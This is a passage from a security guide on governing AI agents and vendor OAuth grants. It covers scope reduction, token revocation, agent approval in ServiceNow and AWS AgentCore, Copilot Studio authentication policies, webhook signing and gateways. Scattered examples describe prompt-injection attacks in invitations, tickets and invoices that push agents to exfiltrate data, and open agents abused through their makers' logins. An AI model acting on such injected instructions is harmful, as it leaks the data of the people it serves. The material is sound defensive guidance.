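The review starts with the grants the inventory found. One product can have many grants, because each employee who connects it creates a separate one in each system. The company should record the product's client ID as well as its name. Vercel published the ID of Context's Google app so that administrators elsewhere could search for it.

Each grant then needs a contract and an owner. A grant with no contract often means that an employee signed up on their own, as happened at Vercel. The reviewer should ask that employee what they use the product for, but if the grant covers mail, files or customer data, the reviewer should suspend it before asking.

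Next, the reviewer compares the scope granted with the scope used. The connected system's logs show which records the vendor has read or changed over the past few months. Suppose the sales manager's chat agent has been running for a year on an administrator's login. Over 90 days it has only created sales leads and looked up which salesperson handles a visitor's company. The grant could change as follows:

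| Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Account behind the grant | An administrator's | A separate account for the chat agent |
| Scopes | Everything the account can do | Use of the data API |
| What the vendor can read | 12,000 customer accounts, 60,000 contacts and 40,000 support cases | The company name and salesperson for 12,000 customer accounts |
| What the vendor can change | Any record | Nothing, but it can create new leads |
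| Permitted network addresses | Any | Four that belong to the vendor |
| Refresh token | Valid until revoked | Expires after 30 days |

Before the change, someone who stole the token could copy 112,000 records, including any passwords that customers had pasted into support cases. After the change, they could copy only a customer list, which a competitor might still want, and they would have to connect through one of the vendor's addresses. Once the new grant works, the administrator has to revoke the old one, or the vendor will hold both.

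The narrower grant may break a feature that did not appear in the 90 days of logs, such as a yearly summary of a visitor's past support cases for renewals. The owner should decide whether that feature is worth giving the vendor access to 40,000 cases. Some vendors offer only one fixed set of scopes. The Cloud Security Alliance advises customers to push back on broad scopes before they buy, when they have the most influence.

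**Network addresses.** Limiting the network addresses that can use a token stopped the theft at Okta. The vendor has to publish its addresses and keep the list current, and the connected system has to support the restriction, which Okta says many providers do not. The limit also fails if an intruder sends requests from the vendor's own servers. A company that cannot block other addresses can at least set an alert for them. Salesloft told its partners to treat a Drift connection from any unlisted address as suspect.

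Okta also recommends Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to the software that requested it. The software signs each request with a private key, and the connected system rejects a token that arrives without a valid signature, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. Both the vendor and the connected system have to support DPoP. An intruder who can run code inside the vendor's service, as at Klue, may also be able to use the key.

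After the thefts, Cloudflare began replacing its integration secrets every week. The intruder had first logged in to Cloudflare's system about 4.5 days before the export. A weekly change at a random time would have fallen within that gap about 64% of the time (4.5 ÷ 7) and forced the intruder to steal a new credential. It would not have helped once the three-minute export began. Shorter token lifetimes also mean more reconnections, and if a connection fails every month, somebody will be tempted to turn off expiry.

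**Unused grants.** The Cloud Security Alliance observes that companies tend to grant access once and never revisit it. Zscaler had a sensible reason to wait before retiring Drift's token, but an administrator can look for remaining uses more quickly by disabling the integration's account for a day and seeing whether anything breaks. If nothing does, they can revoke the grant that week, after checking for monthly or seasonal jobs that need it. Retiring one of the company's own agents takes more steps, done in a particular order.

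A company should practise revoking a grant before it has to do so in a hurry. It can begin with a low-risk product and ask the vendor to keep sending harmless requests while an administrator revokes the grant. The time between the revocation and the last successful request shows how long a thief could keep using a stolen token. The vendor should then try the refresh token, which must also fail. Someone should also find and replace every API key the product uses, because revoking the OAuth grant does not affect those keys.

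The rehearsal should include a day of work without the product. Salesforce announced on 17 June that it had disabled the Klue connection until further notice (*Security Advisory*, 2026). In 2025 it also disconnected Salesloft's main sales product, although Salesloft had found no malicious activity there. The product's users had to import some records from spreadsheets.

A stolen token can expose other credentials stored in the data it gives access to, so revoking the token may not be enough. Google advised Drift's customers to search their Salesforce records for words such as "password" and "secret" and for "AKIA", which marks an AWS key. It is better to run these searches before a breach and remove any credentials found. Anyone who finds an exposed key should replace it at the service that issued it. Vercel warned its customers that deleting their projects or accounts would not make the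 stolen secrets safe.

### What a customer cannot check inside the vendor

A customer can see its own grants and logs, but not how the vendor stores the tokens or which of the vendor's staff can read them. Zscaler's security chief told CyberScoop that he still did not know how the intruder got the tokens out of Drift, or how Salesloft had stored them. A security questionnaire records what the vendor says, and the person who fills it in may not know about an old GitHub token.

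According to CyberScoop, when Salesloft explained the intrusion in September 2025, it did not say how the intruder got into its GitHub account or its AWS environment, or why the company kept OAuth tokens there. Mandiant later mentioned GitHub access tokens and stolen secrets in its summary, but not how the intruder first obtained access. Klue gave CrowdStrike, the security company it hired, unrestricted access to its systems, but CrowdStrike could not establish how the intruder had obtained the GitHub token.

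Vendors can also be wrong about which customers to warn. Context investigated its breach in March 2026 with CrowdStrike's help and notified one customer. It learned only in April, after Vercel supplied information, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens. A customer that hears of a vendor breach should therefore do as Elastic did and revoke the vendor's grants and check its own logs without waiting for a personal notice.

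The tokens or the data may also pass to companies that the customer never chose. Context's agents reached users' applications through another outside service, and Salesloft added three subprocessors (suppliers that handle customers' data) for its products, including Drift, between February and May 2026. A contract can require notice of such changes, a deadline for reporting breaches, a current list of network addresses and help with a revocation test. The customer can verify the last two using its own logs.

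## Approve agents before release and after changes

A company has more control over the agents it builds than over a vendor's servers, because it can decide what each agent may do before anyone uses it. It loses much of that advantage if the approval records only "HR agent, Teams" and not what the agent may do.

### What an approval should fix

An approval sets what an agent is allowed to be, in enough detail for someone to compare it later with the inventory, which describes the agent's current state. It should specify the agent's purpose, owner, version, tools, data, identity, permitted routes and expiry date.

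Some of these entries are easy to write too loosely. "Helps staff with HR questions" would cover almost any later addition, while "answers questions about leave and books days off" gives a reviewer grounds to refuse a payroll tool. The entry for data should name particular records, such as the leave balance of the employee who asks, because "the HR system" also includes salaries. Each route needs its own identity entry, since the agent may run as the employee in Teams and as its maker through a webhook. The expiry date makes somebody look at the agent again even if nothing has changed.

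Approving an agent by name or channel only records a decision, so its other routes stay open. For example, approving the HR agent for Teams does not close its API endpoint, webhook or test draft. Approval by name is weaker still, because a later version or a copy can have the same name. The reviewer should therefore list every working route, either set conditions for it or have someone close it, and try the closed routes before release.

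Surapani and colleagues argue that authorisation should happen at each tool call, not through broad trust given in advance. Even a precise release approval is trust given in advance. A reviewer can decide before release that the HR agent may book leave, but not whether a particular caller may book Friday off for Dana Reyes.

### Approval in ServiceNow's AI Control Tower

AI Control Tower is ServiceNow's application for overseeing AI. The approval process, as ServiceNow documented it in March 2026, works like this:

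1. A user with the "AI steward" role turns on the setting that requires a steward's approval. It is off by default, according to ServiceNow's *Explore Approvals*, and has separate switches for AI systems (which include agents), MCP servers and models.
2. The steward also turns on "Automatically trigger playbooks", so that the platform opens approval requests by itself. Otherwise only a steward can open one, and an agent that no steward has heard of gets no review.
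3. When a request arrives, the steward reads the agent's details.
4. The steward evaluates the agent and can assign parts of this work to other stewards.
5. The steward selects a risk score, writes closing notes, and approves or rejects the agent. Nobody can change the score or the notes afterwards.

ServiceNow's *Create an AI Control Tower Playbook workflow* covers the last three steps. It mentions no separate fields for permitted routes or an expiry date, so a steward may have to put them in the notes. In AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, an account of BodySnatcher, Costello recommends turning on both settings.

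It is less clear whether these settings stop an unapproved agent from running. ServiceNow says that the first setting blocks deployment until a steward approves. A maker who adds an unapproved MCP server sees the error "Approval is needed to display tools" and cannot interact with the server, but ServiceNow gives no such detail for agents. Blocking deployment to a channel would not have stopped Costello, because nobody had deployed the agent he ran to one. Blocking activation would have stopped him, because his route worked only with active agents. ServiceNow does require approval before someone activates a skill (a single AI function, such as summarising a ticket) from its administration page, and says that customers may use only approved models, skills and AI systems. But it does not explain what happens when a program calls an agent that is active and unapproved.

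ServiceNow's documentation for the newer Brazil release, *Exploring Super Intelligence Control Tower* (the product's new name), updated in September 2026, describes playbooks that take an agent through onboarding, assessment, building and testing, and deployment, with approvals along the way. It describes no check that refuses an unapproved agent when it makes a call, so it's unclear whether Brazil has one. According to ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes*, Brazil also adds policies that block a chosen agent outright and can apply to a whole department, but somebody has to know about an agent to block it this way.

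A company can check this on a test instance. With approval required, a maker builds a harmless agent and tries to activate it without approval. If the agent activates, the maker calls it from chat, from a workflow and through the A2A interface. The test should also include an agent that was active before the steward turned the setting on, and one that its maker edited after a steward approved it.

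### A trial of registry-based approval on AgentCore

AWS's registry, the catalogue in which teams enter their agents by hand, became generally available on 31 August 2026. Kang and Wang (2026) tried to use it for more than listing agents in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*. They argue that an agent should be registered before anyone evaluates it, and that each later change in its state should depend on test results.

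Their scheme has five states. A draft agent is for development only. An approved agent has passed its first tests and can enter limited trials, and a published agent serves production traffic. Deprecated agents are being phased out, and retired agents no longer run. Moving from draft to approved requires, among other things, scores of at least 0.90 for correctness and 0.70 for helpfulness. Moving from approved to published requires continued good results and a person's agreement.

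Kang and Wang registered six HR and compliance agents, all with the same four tools and mock data. Two used Anthropic's Sonnet 4, two used its Haiku 4.5 and two used Amazon's Nova Pro. One agent in each pair ran on AWS's managed hosting and the other on hosting the customer arranged. While all six agents were still drafts, a script sent each one five prompts, for 30 calls in all.

Kang and Wang recorded a pass for every agent and moved the four Sonnet and Haiku agents to the published stage. They kept the two Nova Pro agents at the approved stage because Nova Pro scored only 0.22 for helpfulness in longer conversations. One of those two agents had also scored 0.80 for correctness in the first round, below the trial's threshold of 0.90. A company that copies this design should have software compare each score with its threshold, because people can easily accept a "pass" in a results table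 without checking it.

Published agents also had to pass a fresh evaluation every seven days. If one went longer, the system would flag it as stale, retest it, and deprecate it if it failed. No agent went stale during the trial. Kang and Wang backdated some timestamps and confirmed that the flag appeared, but they only simulated a demotion. The trial shows that the system can detect an old date, but it gives little evidence of how the process would work on a production agent that people depend on.

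The tests mostly measured the quality of the agents' answers. None of the listed thresholds covers who can call an agent or whose permissions it uses, so an agent could score perfectly and still have an open webhook that runs on a manager's login.

### Hidden from search but still callable

The 30 test calls are the best evidence on whether a registry state blocks calls. Kang and Wang define a draft as an agent that nobody can discover and that serves no traffic, yet their script called six drafts and got answers, so draft status alone did not stop a direct call. The script presumably had valid credentials, so a stranger might not have been able to do the same.

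AWS calls the registry a "fully managed discovery service" and hosts the agents separately, in AgentCore Runtime. A record can be a draft, pending approval, approved, rejected or deprecated, and only approved records appear in searches, according to AWS's *Search for registry records*. The control AWS describes applies to search results, although AWS writes that administrators control what builders can "discover and use". Whether a call succeeds depends on the caller's permissions for the runtime and the endpoint. Kang and Wang's design also separates shutting down a retired agent's runtime from changing its status.

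AWS's list has no "published" status, so a search of its registry could have returned the two Nova Pro agents that Kang and Wang held back if the agents' records were marked Approved. Kang and Wang's sample code has the calling program check for "PUBLISHED" before it calls an agent. A program without that check could have found the two agents and used them.

Removing an agent from registry search does not stop unmanaged callers that already have its address, such as a forgotten script or an online form that posts to an old webhook. A registry record can even help such callers because, as the consultancy Caylent describes, it includes the agent's connection details. Anyone who copied those details while the record was approved still has them after an administrator deprecates it.

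Hiding an agent does prevent new uses. If a company's agents can find each other only through the registry, an orchestrator will not select one that failed its review. People looking for something to reuse will not come across it either.

To stop calls as well, the company has to connect approval to permission. On AgentCore, a small program could give production callers permission to use an agent's endpoint when a reviewer approves the agent, and withdraw it when the approval expires. A tester can then reject a harmless agent's record and call the agent with a production caller's credentials. If the call succeeds, approval still controls only discovery. Other platforms may already do some of this. UiPath, which sells automation software, says it enforces some policy limits, such as a minimum score for an agent, both when a maker builds the agent and when it runs.

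### Changes that need a new approval

An agent can change a great deal while its name and channel stay the same. Six kinds of change should send it back to a reviewer:

| Change | Why the old approval no longer covers it |
|---|---|
| A new tool | The agent can take actions that the reviewer never considered |
| A reworded tool description | The model may start using the tool in situations where it did not before |
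| Wider data | The agent can reveal more, and the new data may contain a stranger's instructions |
| A new trigger | Other callers can start the agent, perhaps under another identity |
| A new model | The same request may lead to different tool calls |
| Delegation to another agent | The second agent has its own instructions, memory and credentials |

As Surapani and colleagues describe it, an agent's model picks tools by reading their descriptions, so new wording can change the agent's behaviour while the tool's code stays the same. If the tool comes from an outside MCP server, the server's operator can reword the description without anyone at the company changing the agent. The reviewer should keep a copy of each approved description, and a scheduled program can compare it with the current one.

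An agent with access to more data can encounter hostile instructions, like those in the support ticket in Costello's recruitment experiment. If the HR agent can read a shared inbox, for example, anyone who can email that inbox can try to influence the agent.

The AgentCore trial shows why a new model needs review. Kang and Wang gave all six agents the same tools, but which tools the agents published depended on the model. ServiceNow's separate switch for approving models does not replace this review, because a model that works well in one agent may work badly in another.

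A company that lets one agent delegate to another needs to track changes to both. Suppose the company lets the HR agent call a travel agent, and a month later the travel agent gets a tool for ordering company credit cards. Nobody has edited the HR agent, but its callers may now be able to order a card through it.

Changes to an agent's instructions are harder to sort by risk. Kang and Wang give prompt-only changes as an example of low-risk updates that could get faster approval. That is reasonable for a new greeting, but deleting "ask the employee before booking" is also a prompt-only change, and it could let the agent book without asking. A reviewer should see any edit that affects confirmation, refusals or the choice of tools.

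All of this is easier if the platform keeps the approved version fixed, as Bedrock does with its numbered versions. Reltio's *Agent states in Agent Builder* describes a platform that also keeps the approved version live until a reviewer accepts a new one.

A registry that holds only a description of the agent can't detect changes to the agent itself. When AWS's registry was in preview, updating any record returned it to draft, so the publisher had to submit it again. InfoQ (2026) warned that this would cause friction for agents that change often. The rule could also miss important changes. Correcting a spelling mistake in the record would start a new review, but adding a tool to the agent would not, unless a person or program also updated the record.

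### One review for every agent, or several levels

Giving every agent the same review is simple and avoids arguments about which agents are risky, but requests can pile up. If 14 requests arrive each week and the reviewers can handle 10, 52 will be waiting after 13 weeks, and a new one will take more than five weeks. If automated checks could handle six of the 14, the reviewers would receive eight a week and could start to clear the backlog.

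A workable division might look like this, with the riskiest feature of an agent deciding its tier:

| Tier | Which agents | Review | Approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Agents for signed-in employees that only read information open to all staff | Automated check of settings and routes | 12 months |
| Medium | Agents that read restricted data or change records, always with the caller's own permissions | One reviewer and the owner of the connected system | 6 months |
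| High | Agents that outsiders can call, that use anyone else's permissions, that move money or change access rights, or that call other agents | Two reviewers, the system's owner and a test of every route | 3 to 6 months |

A maker in a hurry may describe an agent as low risk, so a program should assign the agent's risk tier based on settings it can read, such as the login requirement and the tools' permissions, rather than on the maker's own rating. The program should recalculate the tier after each change.

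AWS's registry has a simpler division, in which administrators can turn on automatic approval for development environments. Submitted records are then approved and appear in search without review. This saves time, but an agent in development can still have a login to a live system.

Automated checks are cheap compared with a reviewer's time. Kang and Wang put the cost of evaluating one agent four times a month at $2.10, which pays for a model to judge its answers. At that rate, evaluating 100 agents would cost $210 a month.

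### Will slow approval drive people to unregistered agents?

Employees may not wait for an agent to be approved, just as they may not wait for approval to connect outside products. They might share the agent's test link with colleagues or build the agent on a platform the company doesn't monitor. The company would then know less about its agents than it did before it introduced the review.

The objection is plausible, but the surveys of unknown agents do not test it, because they report how many companies found such agents and not why employees did not register them. A company can check the objection against its own figures. If the departments that wait longest for approval also have the most unlisted agents at the next reconciliation, the delay is probably part of the cause.

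Companies should speed up agent review rather than drop it. A maker should be able to start building at once, with invented data and an automatic expiry date, and ask for approval only when the agent is ready for real users. Low-risk agents can get an answer the same day. For other agents, the company can set a deadline, and if the reviewer misses it, the request should go to the reviewer's manager. Overdue requests should not be approved automatically, because the most complicated agents take the longest to review and would be the most likely to get through without review.

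People also need to be able to register an existing agent without getting into trouble. If the first person to report one gets a reprimand and loses the agent, others won't report theirs.

### One agent through a first approval and a later change

Suppose a finance team builds an agent that tells suppliers whether the company has paid their invoices. The maker asks for approval of "Invoice agent, supplier portal". Outsiders will use it, so it goes into the high tier.

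The reviewers find three problems. The agent logs in to the accounting system with its maker's account, which can open every supplier's records. Its API endpoint accepts calls from any employee's account, though only the portal needs to call it. The lookup tool accepts whatever supplier number appears in the message, so one supplier could ask about another.

The maker gives the agent its own read-only account, limits the endpoint to the portal's program, and has the tool take the supplier number from the portal's login. The reviewers then log in as an invented supplier and ask about another supplier's invoice. They also call the API from an ordinary employee's account and try the draft. When all three attempts fail, they approve version 4 on 12 January.

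In April, suppliers keep asking the agent to correct their phone numbers, so the maker adds a tool called "Update contact details". This creates version 5, while the portal stays on version 4. The tool's description mentions only phone numbers and email addresses, but the reviewers check its permissions and find it can write to any field in a supplier's record, including the bank account. Someone who had broken into a supplier's portal account could have asked the agent to redirect the next payment.

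The maker restricts the tool to changing phone numbers and email addresses. The head of accounts payable points out that her team emails suppliers to confirm any change of bank details, so an intruder who could change a supplier's email address could also answer that message. Version 6 can change only the phone number, and her team agrees not to confirm bank details by phone.

| Item | Approved in January | Approved in April |
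|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Tell suppliers whether an invoice has been paid | The same, and correct their phone numbers |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable | Head of accounts payable |
| Version | 4 | 6 |
| Tools | Look up an invoice | Look up an invoice; change a phone number |
| Data | Invoices of the supplier who is logged in | The same, and that supplier's phone number |
| Identity | The agent's own account, read-only | The agent's own account, which can also write the phone number |
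| Permitted routes | Calls from the supplier portal's program | Calls from the supplier portal's program |
| Expiry | 12 July | 12 July |

Before release, a reviewer uses the agent's account to try to change a made-up supplier's bank details directly in the accounting system. The accounting system has to refuse the change, because a refusal from the agent might depend on how someone words the request. The expiry date stays at 12 July because the April review covered only the new tool and what it affected. Approval for version 4 ends once the portal has moved to version 6, and the maker closes any endpoint still running version 4.

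## Restrict who can call an agent and whose permissions it uses

Before the invoice agent's release, its maker limited which program could call it and, separately, gave it a weaker account in the accounting system. A company has to make both decisions for every route. Suppose the HR agent can look up employee records and the company has 800 employees. The decisions combine like this:

| | Tools use the caller's permissions | Tools use the maker's login |
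|---|---|---|
| Only signed-in employees can call | Each employee can reach one record, their own | Each employee can reach all 800 records |
| Anyone with the address can call | A stranger has no HR account, so the lookup fails | A stranger can reach all 800 records |

An open agent that runs on its maker's login is the worst combination because a stranger can use the maker's access through it. Each of the other combinations has at least one restriction that limits the damage. A theft through the open agent would also be hard to investigate, because the HR system would record 800 lookups by the maker, and Datadog found that Copilot Studio does not create its usual interaction record for an anonymous conversation.

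An open agent can leak information even if it doesn't use its maker's login. In an illustrative scenario based on known and emerging attack techniques, Microsoft describes a public support chatbot with customer information in its knowledge base. An attacker questions the bot to learn which sources and tools it has, then extracts what the sources contain. The HR system can refuse a caller who has no account, but a document uploaded to the agent may have no such check.

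An agent's use of its maker's login is easier to overlook when every caller is a signed-in employee. Microsoft warns that this use bypasses separation of duties, the principle that nobody should both request and approve the same thing. If the maker of an expenses agent can approve claims, an employee could ask the agent to approve their own claim, and the finance system would record the approval as the maker's. The agent's access also changes with the maker's job. If the maker becomes payroll manager, everyone who uses the agent may gain access to payroll, even though nobody has edited the agent.

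### Blocking maker credentials

Microsoft has an administrator setting that blocks maker credentials in Copilot Studio. According to a notice reposted by the IT firm itelio, the setting covers every tool in an agent, leaves end-user credentials as the only option, and is off by default. Microsoft planned to make it generally available on 25 August 2026, but that date needs checking because an earlier notice on itelio listed the release for autumn 2025.

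When the block is on, makers can choose only user authentication when they add a tool. An administrator should test whether the block also stops tools that already run on a maker's login.

The block is a poor fit for agents that start from a webhook or a schedule. These agents have no signed-in user and need their own identity with narrow permissions. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?*, from November 2026, explains that an agent can have its own identity, act for a signed-in user, or have a full Microsoft 365 account that lets it join Teams and Outlook. Administrators govern these arrangements differently, so the approval should specify which one each route uses.

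The same post recommends a list of approved connectors for each environment (a separate area of the platform with its own agents and rules). The list limits what an agent can do even if somebody later gives its account more permissions.

### What an agent's ID allows, and what secrets and tokens add

The Direct Line API lets a web page or custom program open a conversation with a Copilot Studio agent, post the user's messages and collect the replies.

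Microsoft's *Configure web and Direct Line channel security* warns that a new agent is immediately available on its demo website and custom website channels to anyone who knows its ID. Colleagues can find the ID in Copilot Studio or get it from someone else. In the example in Microsoft's *Publish an agent to mobile or custom apps*, a program gets a conversation token by sending a plain web request, without a secret, to the agent's token address.

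The agent's login setting then determines what a stranger can do. If the agent requires no login, they can use it. If its maker set up authentication manually, the "Require users to sign in" option controls whether people have to log in before they chat. Microsoft strongly recommends turning this on for agents that handle sensitive information. With it off, the agent asks for a login only when the conversation reaches something that needs one, so a stranger can use everything before that point.

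The maker can also turn on "Require secured access". The calling program must then present a secret or a token obtained with that secret. The secret works until someone regenerates it, so it should stay on a server. A web page or phone app should receive only a token, because users may be able to read the code there.

Each token works for one conversation and expires after a set time, which is 30 minutes in Microsoft's example. But a program can refresh an unexpired token any number of times, so someone who steals a token may be able to use that conversation for much longer by repeatedly refreshing it. Regenerating the secret disconnects anyone using a token obtained with it. Copilot Studio supplies two secrets that work at the same time, so a company can move its programs to one before it regenerates the other.

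A secret identifies the calling program but not the person using it. If a staff web page holds the secret and doesn't require a login, anyone who can open the page can use the agent.

Changes to the secured access setting can take up to two hours to take effect, so an agent may still be open if its maker announces it within two hours of turning secured access on.

### Why blocking Direct Line breaks the recommended client

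An administrator might block the Direct Line channel to make employees log in before they see anything. But this also disables the client that Microsoft recommends for custom employee apps, which is in the Microsoft 365 Agents SDK, a developer toolkit. Microsoft's *The Admin Control That Closes the Door Before "Hello"* explains that a single switch controls both connections.

The recommended client gets no response from the agent until the user has logged in. With raw Direct Line, a conversation starts as soon as the program connects, and if the agent uses manual authentication, the visitor sees a sign-in message that the maker can edit. The visitor learns that the agent exists, but this exposure is small and matters mainly if the message mentions something internal.

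In 2026, Microsoft introduced a policy called "Require Microsoft authentication", which solves the problem by restricting the login method while leaving the channel on. Makers can then choose only "Authenticate with Microsoft", which raw Direct Line does not support. A Direct Line program can still reach the address, but it gets an error before it receives any content. The recommended client keeps working.

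It is one of four policies an administrator can set for an environment:

| Policy | What makers can choose | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | Any method, including anonymous access | Nothing |
| Require Microsoft authentication | Authenticate with Microsoft | Anonymous access and all manual authentication |
| Require Entra authentication | Authenticate with Microsoft, or manual authentication with Entra ID (Microsoft's identity service) | Anonymous access and manual authentication with other OAuth providers |
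| Allow all supported authentication methods | Authenticate with Microsoft, or either form of manual authentication | Anonymous access |

The names are easy to misread. "No authentication" lets each maker decide whether to require a login, rather than turning logins off. "Allow all supported authentication methods" blocks anonymous agents, although it sounds like the loosest policy. Microsoft's description of it, "no authentication is blocked", means that it blocks the option called "No authentication".

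The feature was still in preview in June 2026, and Microsoft does not intend preview features for production use. A notice on itelio gives 2 September 2026 as the general release date for a group of agent security controls that appears to include this feature, so it should be out of preview by now. However, Microsoft missed the date given in an earlier itelio notice, 21 December 2025. To check whether the feature is still in preview, an administrator can first look at the title of the settings pane, which included the word "preview" in June.

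A company may also have an older data policy that blocks anonymous access. If the two conflict, the stricter one applies when the agent runs.

### Planning the change for 40 agents

The new policy applies to existing agents too. A published agent that does not comply stops responding, and its maker cannot publish updates until they change its login setting.

Microsoft suggests counting the affected agents with the Copilot Studio Kit, whose inventory has a column called "End User Authentication Type". Only agents marked "Integrated" comply with "Require Microsoft authentication". A blank means the agent requires no authentication.

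Suppose an environment has 40 agents:

| Value in the column | All agents | Published agents |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 22 | 17 |
| Custom Entra ID | 9 | 8 |
| Generic OAuth 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Blank | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 31 |

"Require Microsoft authentication" would stop 8 + 2 + 4 = 14 published agents. Four unpublished ones would also need a new login setting before release. "Require Entra authentication" would stop six published agents, and "Allow all supported authentication methods" would stop four. The administrator can therefore tighten the policy in stages:

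1. Deal with the four open agents immediately. Suppose two are internal agents whose makers turned off the login for testing. Those makers should switch to "Authenticate with Microsoft". Another answers job applicants on the public website, and the fourth belongs to the telephone help line.

2. Move the two public agents to their own environment, since Microsoft advises against mixing employee and customer agents. Some products need an agent without a user login. In Luware's *Copilot*, the instructions for connecting a contact-centre product called Nimbus tell the maker to select "No authentication" and require a secret. The strict policy would break that connection. Neither public agent should use an employee's login.

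3. Set "Allow all supported authentication methods". This stops makers from releasing new anonymous agents and should not interrupt any of the others.

4. Ask the makers of the remaining ten agents to change their login settings. Before each change, a developer should check whether a web page or app calls the agent through raw Direct Line and, if so, move it to the recommended client. An agent for contractors who have no Microsoft account may belong in another environment.

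5. Switch to "Require Microsoft authentication" at a quiet time, then call every published agent. Somebody should be ready to restore the previous policy if an important agent stops.

The administrator should email the makers well before the last step. Copilot Studio notifies makers in managed environments when their login method is no longer available, but by then their agents may already have stopped.

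### How to protect a webhook

The HR agent's webhook currently starts a run for anyone who has its address. A Microsoft login suits a person in a chat window, but a webhook call comes from a program, so the online form and the program that receives its requests can share a secret key instead.

Before sending a request, the form takes the message m, the current time t and a unique request ID n, and uses the key k to compute a signature:

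s = HMAC(k, t, n, m)

HMAC is a standard function that turns a key and some text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly produce the right code without the key, and any change to the text almost certainly changes the code. The form sends its own name, m, t, n and s, but never k. Before starting the agent, the receiver takes these steps:

1. Look up the sender on a list of programs permitted to start this agent, and reject the request if it is missing. Each sender has its own key.
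2. Recompute the signature from the request as it arrived, and reject the request if the two signatures differ.
3. Reject the request if its time is more than five minutes from the receiver's clock.
4. Reject the request if its ID has already appeared. Otherwise, save the ID and start the agent.

| Check | Attack it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Someone who knows the address invents a request, or changes "Friday" to "all of June" in a genuine one | An exact copy of a genuine request |
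| Timestamp | Someone resends a request they found in last month's log | A copy sent within five minutes |
| Rejection of repeats | Someone resends a request straight away | A new request signed with a stolen key |
| List of permitted senders | A form left over from a trial uses its valid key to start an agent it has no approval for | A false request entered into an approved form |

The signature has to cover the timestamp and the ID, or a thief could attach new ones to an old message. The receiver has to store each ID for as long as it would accept the request's timestamp. If it allows five minutes either way, a request from a sender whose clock runs fast could stay acceptable for ten minutes. At two requests a second, the receiver would have to store 2 × 600 = 1,200 IDs, which takes very little memory.

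Honest senders also sometimes repeat a request because the first reply got lost. The receiver can then return the original result without running the agent again, which matters more for payments than for requests for days off.

These checks don't show who filled in the form. If a stranger enters Dana Reyes's name, the form will sign the request correctly and the HR agent will book a day off for her. ServiceNow's account linking had a similar weakness, because it trusted an email address that the sender supplied. The form should require a login and take the employee's identity from the login.

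Some platforms may not let a maker add these checks to a webhook. In that case, the company can put a small program in front of the webhook to run them, provided the webhook's original address rejects calls that don't come from that program.

### A central gateway or checks closer to the data

Larger companies often direct calls through a gateway, a central program that checks them before passing them on. A gateway can sit in front of the agents, in front of their tools, or both.

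| Where the check happens | What it does well | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Central gateway | Applies the same caller rules, limits and logging to many agents | Has no effect on calls that go around it |
| The agent | Can use the conversation and earlier steps to judge an action | Has no effect on calls made directly to a tool |
| Each tool or connected system | Can refuse an action whichever route the request took | Often has only a credential, with no record of the person or task behind it |

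Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to place a check. A check close to the model has more context, but one close to the data is harder to avoid. In an example they give, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a hidden request to email the user's salary details to an outside address.

Suppose a user asks an agent for a summary, and hidden text in an invitation causes the agent to try to email an outside recipient. If a gateway at the email service receives only a valid token and the recipient's address, it must either block all outside email or let this message through. A check in the agent's orchestration layer can refuse the request without recognising the hidden text as malicious, because the user asked only for a summary and the request to send email came from the invitation. But only a check at the email service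 can stop calls that bypass the orchestration layer. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks.

Suppose the company puts a gateway in front of the HR agent and reconfigures Teams and the online form to use it, but the agent's original API endpoint still works. A script from the trial still has the endpoint's address and secret. The script's calls bypass the gateway, so the gateway's rules don't apply to them and its log doesn't show them.

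The endpoint itself has to reject every caller except the gateway. In Copilot Studio, the company can turn on secured access, give one secret to the gateway, regenerate the other, and check after two hours that the script fails. If the script had the gateway's secret, the company has to replace that too. The agent should still require users to log in, because the gateway's secret identifies only the gateway.

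A platform can also restrict which tools each agent can call. In *Copilot Studio*, Gomez (2026) describes an order-management demonstration he built with three specialist agents and an MCP server that offered eight tools. He gave the sales agent four of the tools and the finance and inventory agents two each. Copilot Studio enforced these limits, so the finance agent could not look up inventory even if a hostile prompt told it to.

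Gomez looked for the corresponding check on the server and found none. The server required no key, token or identity, and according to his setup notes it was available through a public address, so anyone with that address could have used all eight tools. He had built the server himself and does not blame Copilot Studio, which did what its documentation describes. The case is a demonstration with a sample database, but a reviewer who read only the agents' settings would have made the same mistake.

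Gomez suggests moving the permissions to the server. Microsoft's SQL MCP Server can apply rules to individual tables and fields no matter which agent calls it. Its standard tools are generic, and one of them, read_records, can read everything the server exposes unless those rules restrict it. A list of permitted tools on the agent would therefore give almost no indication of which data the agent can reach.

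**Checks on each tool call.** Microsoft Defender can check each tool call or knowledge search by a Copilot Studio agent before it runs. Copilot Studio sends Defender the planned action, its details and the results of earlier steps, and Defender allows or blocks the action. In one of Microsoft's scenarios, an outsider emails a finance agent an invoice with hidden instructions to search for sensitive information and send it back, and Defender blocks the search.

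Microsoft's post describes three such scenarios but doesn't report how often the check misses attacks or raises false alarms. The check also runs only when Copilot Studio requests it, so it would not have covered direct calls to Gomez's server.

Surapani and colleagues estimate that a check based on the task and its history may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds per check, a run with 50 tool calls would take five seconds longer. A company can use quick, fixed rules for harmless reads and save the slower checks for actions such as payments.

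A company with only a few agents should start by putting access checks on the agents' endpoints and connected systems, since those checks still apply when a caller finds another route. A gateway becomes worthwhile when the same rules are difficult to maintain in dozens of places, but the checks behind it should stay in place.

### What an authorised caller can still ask for

Checking that a caller has a genuine login and permission to use an agent does not limit what the caller asks it to do. In another of Microsoft's scenarios, where every login is genuine, a malicious employee adds hidden text to a SharePoint document that they are allowed to edit. The text leads an agent to open a confidential file that the employee cannot read and to try to email it outside the company.

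Each caller therefore needs limits on actions and records as well as permission to call. The HR agent's online form might have these:

- It can book leave but cannot search records.
- It can book only for the employee who is logged in to the form.
- It can book at most ten days in one request, and anything longer goes to a manager.
- It can make 50 bookings a day across all employees.

The HR system or the tool has to enforce these limits, because the agent's instructions alone are too easy to get around.

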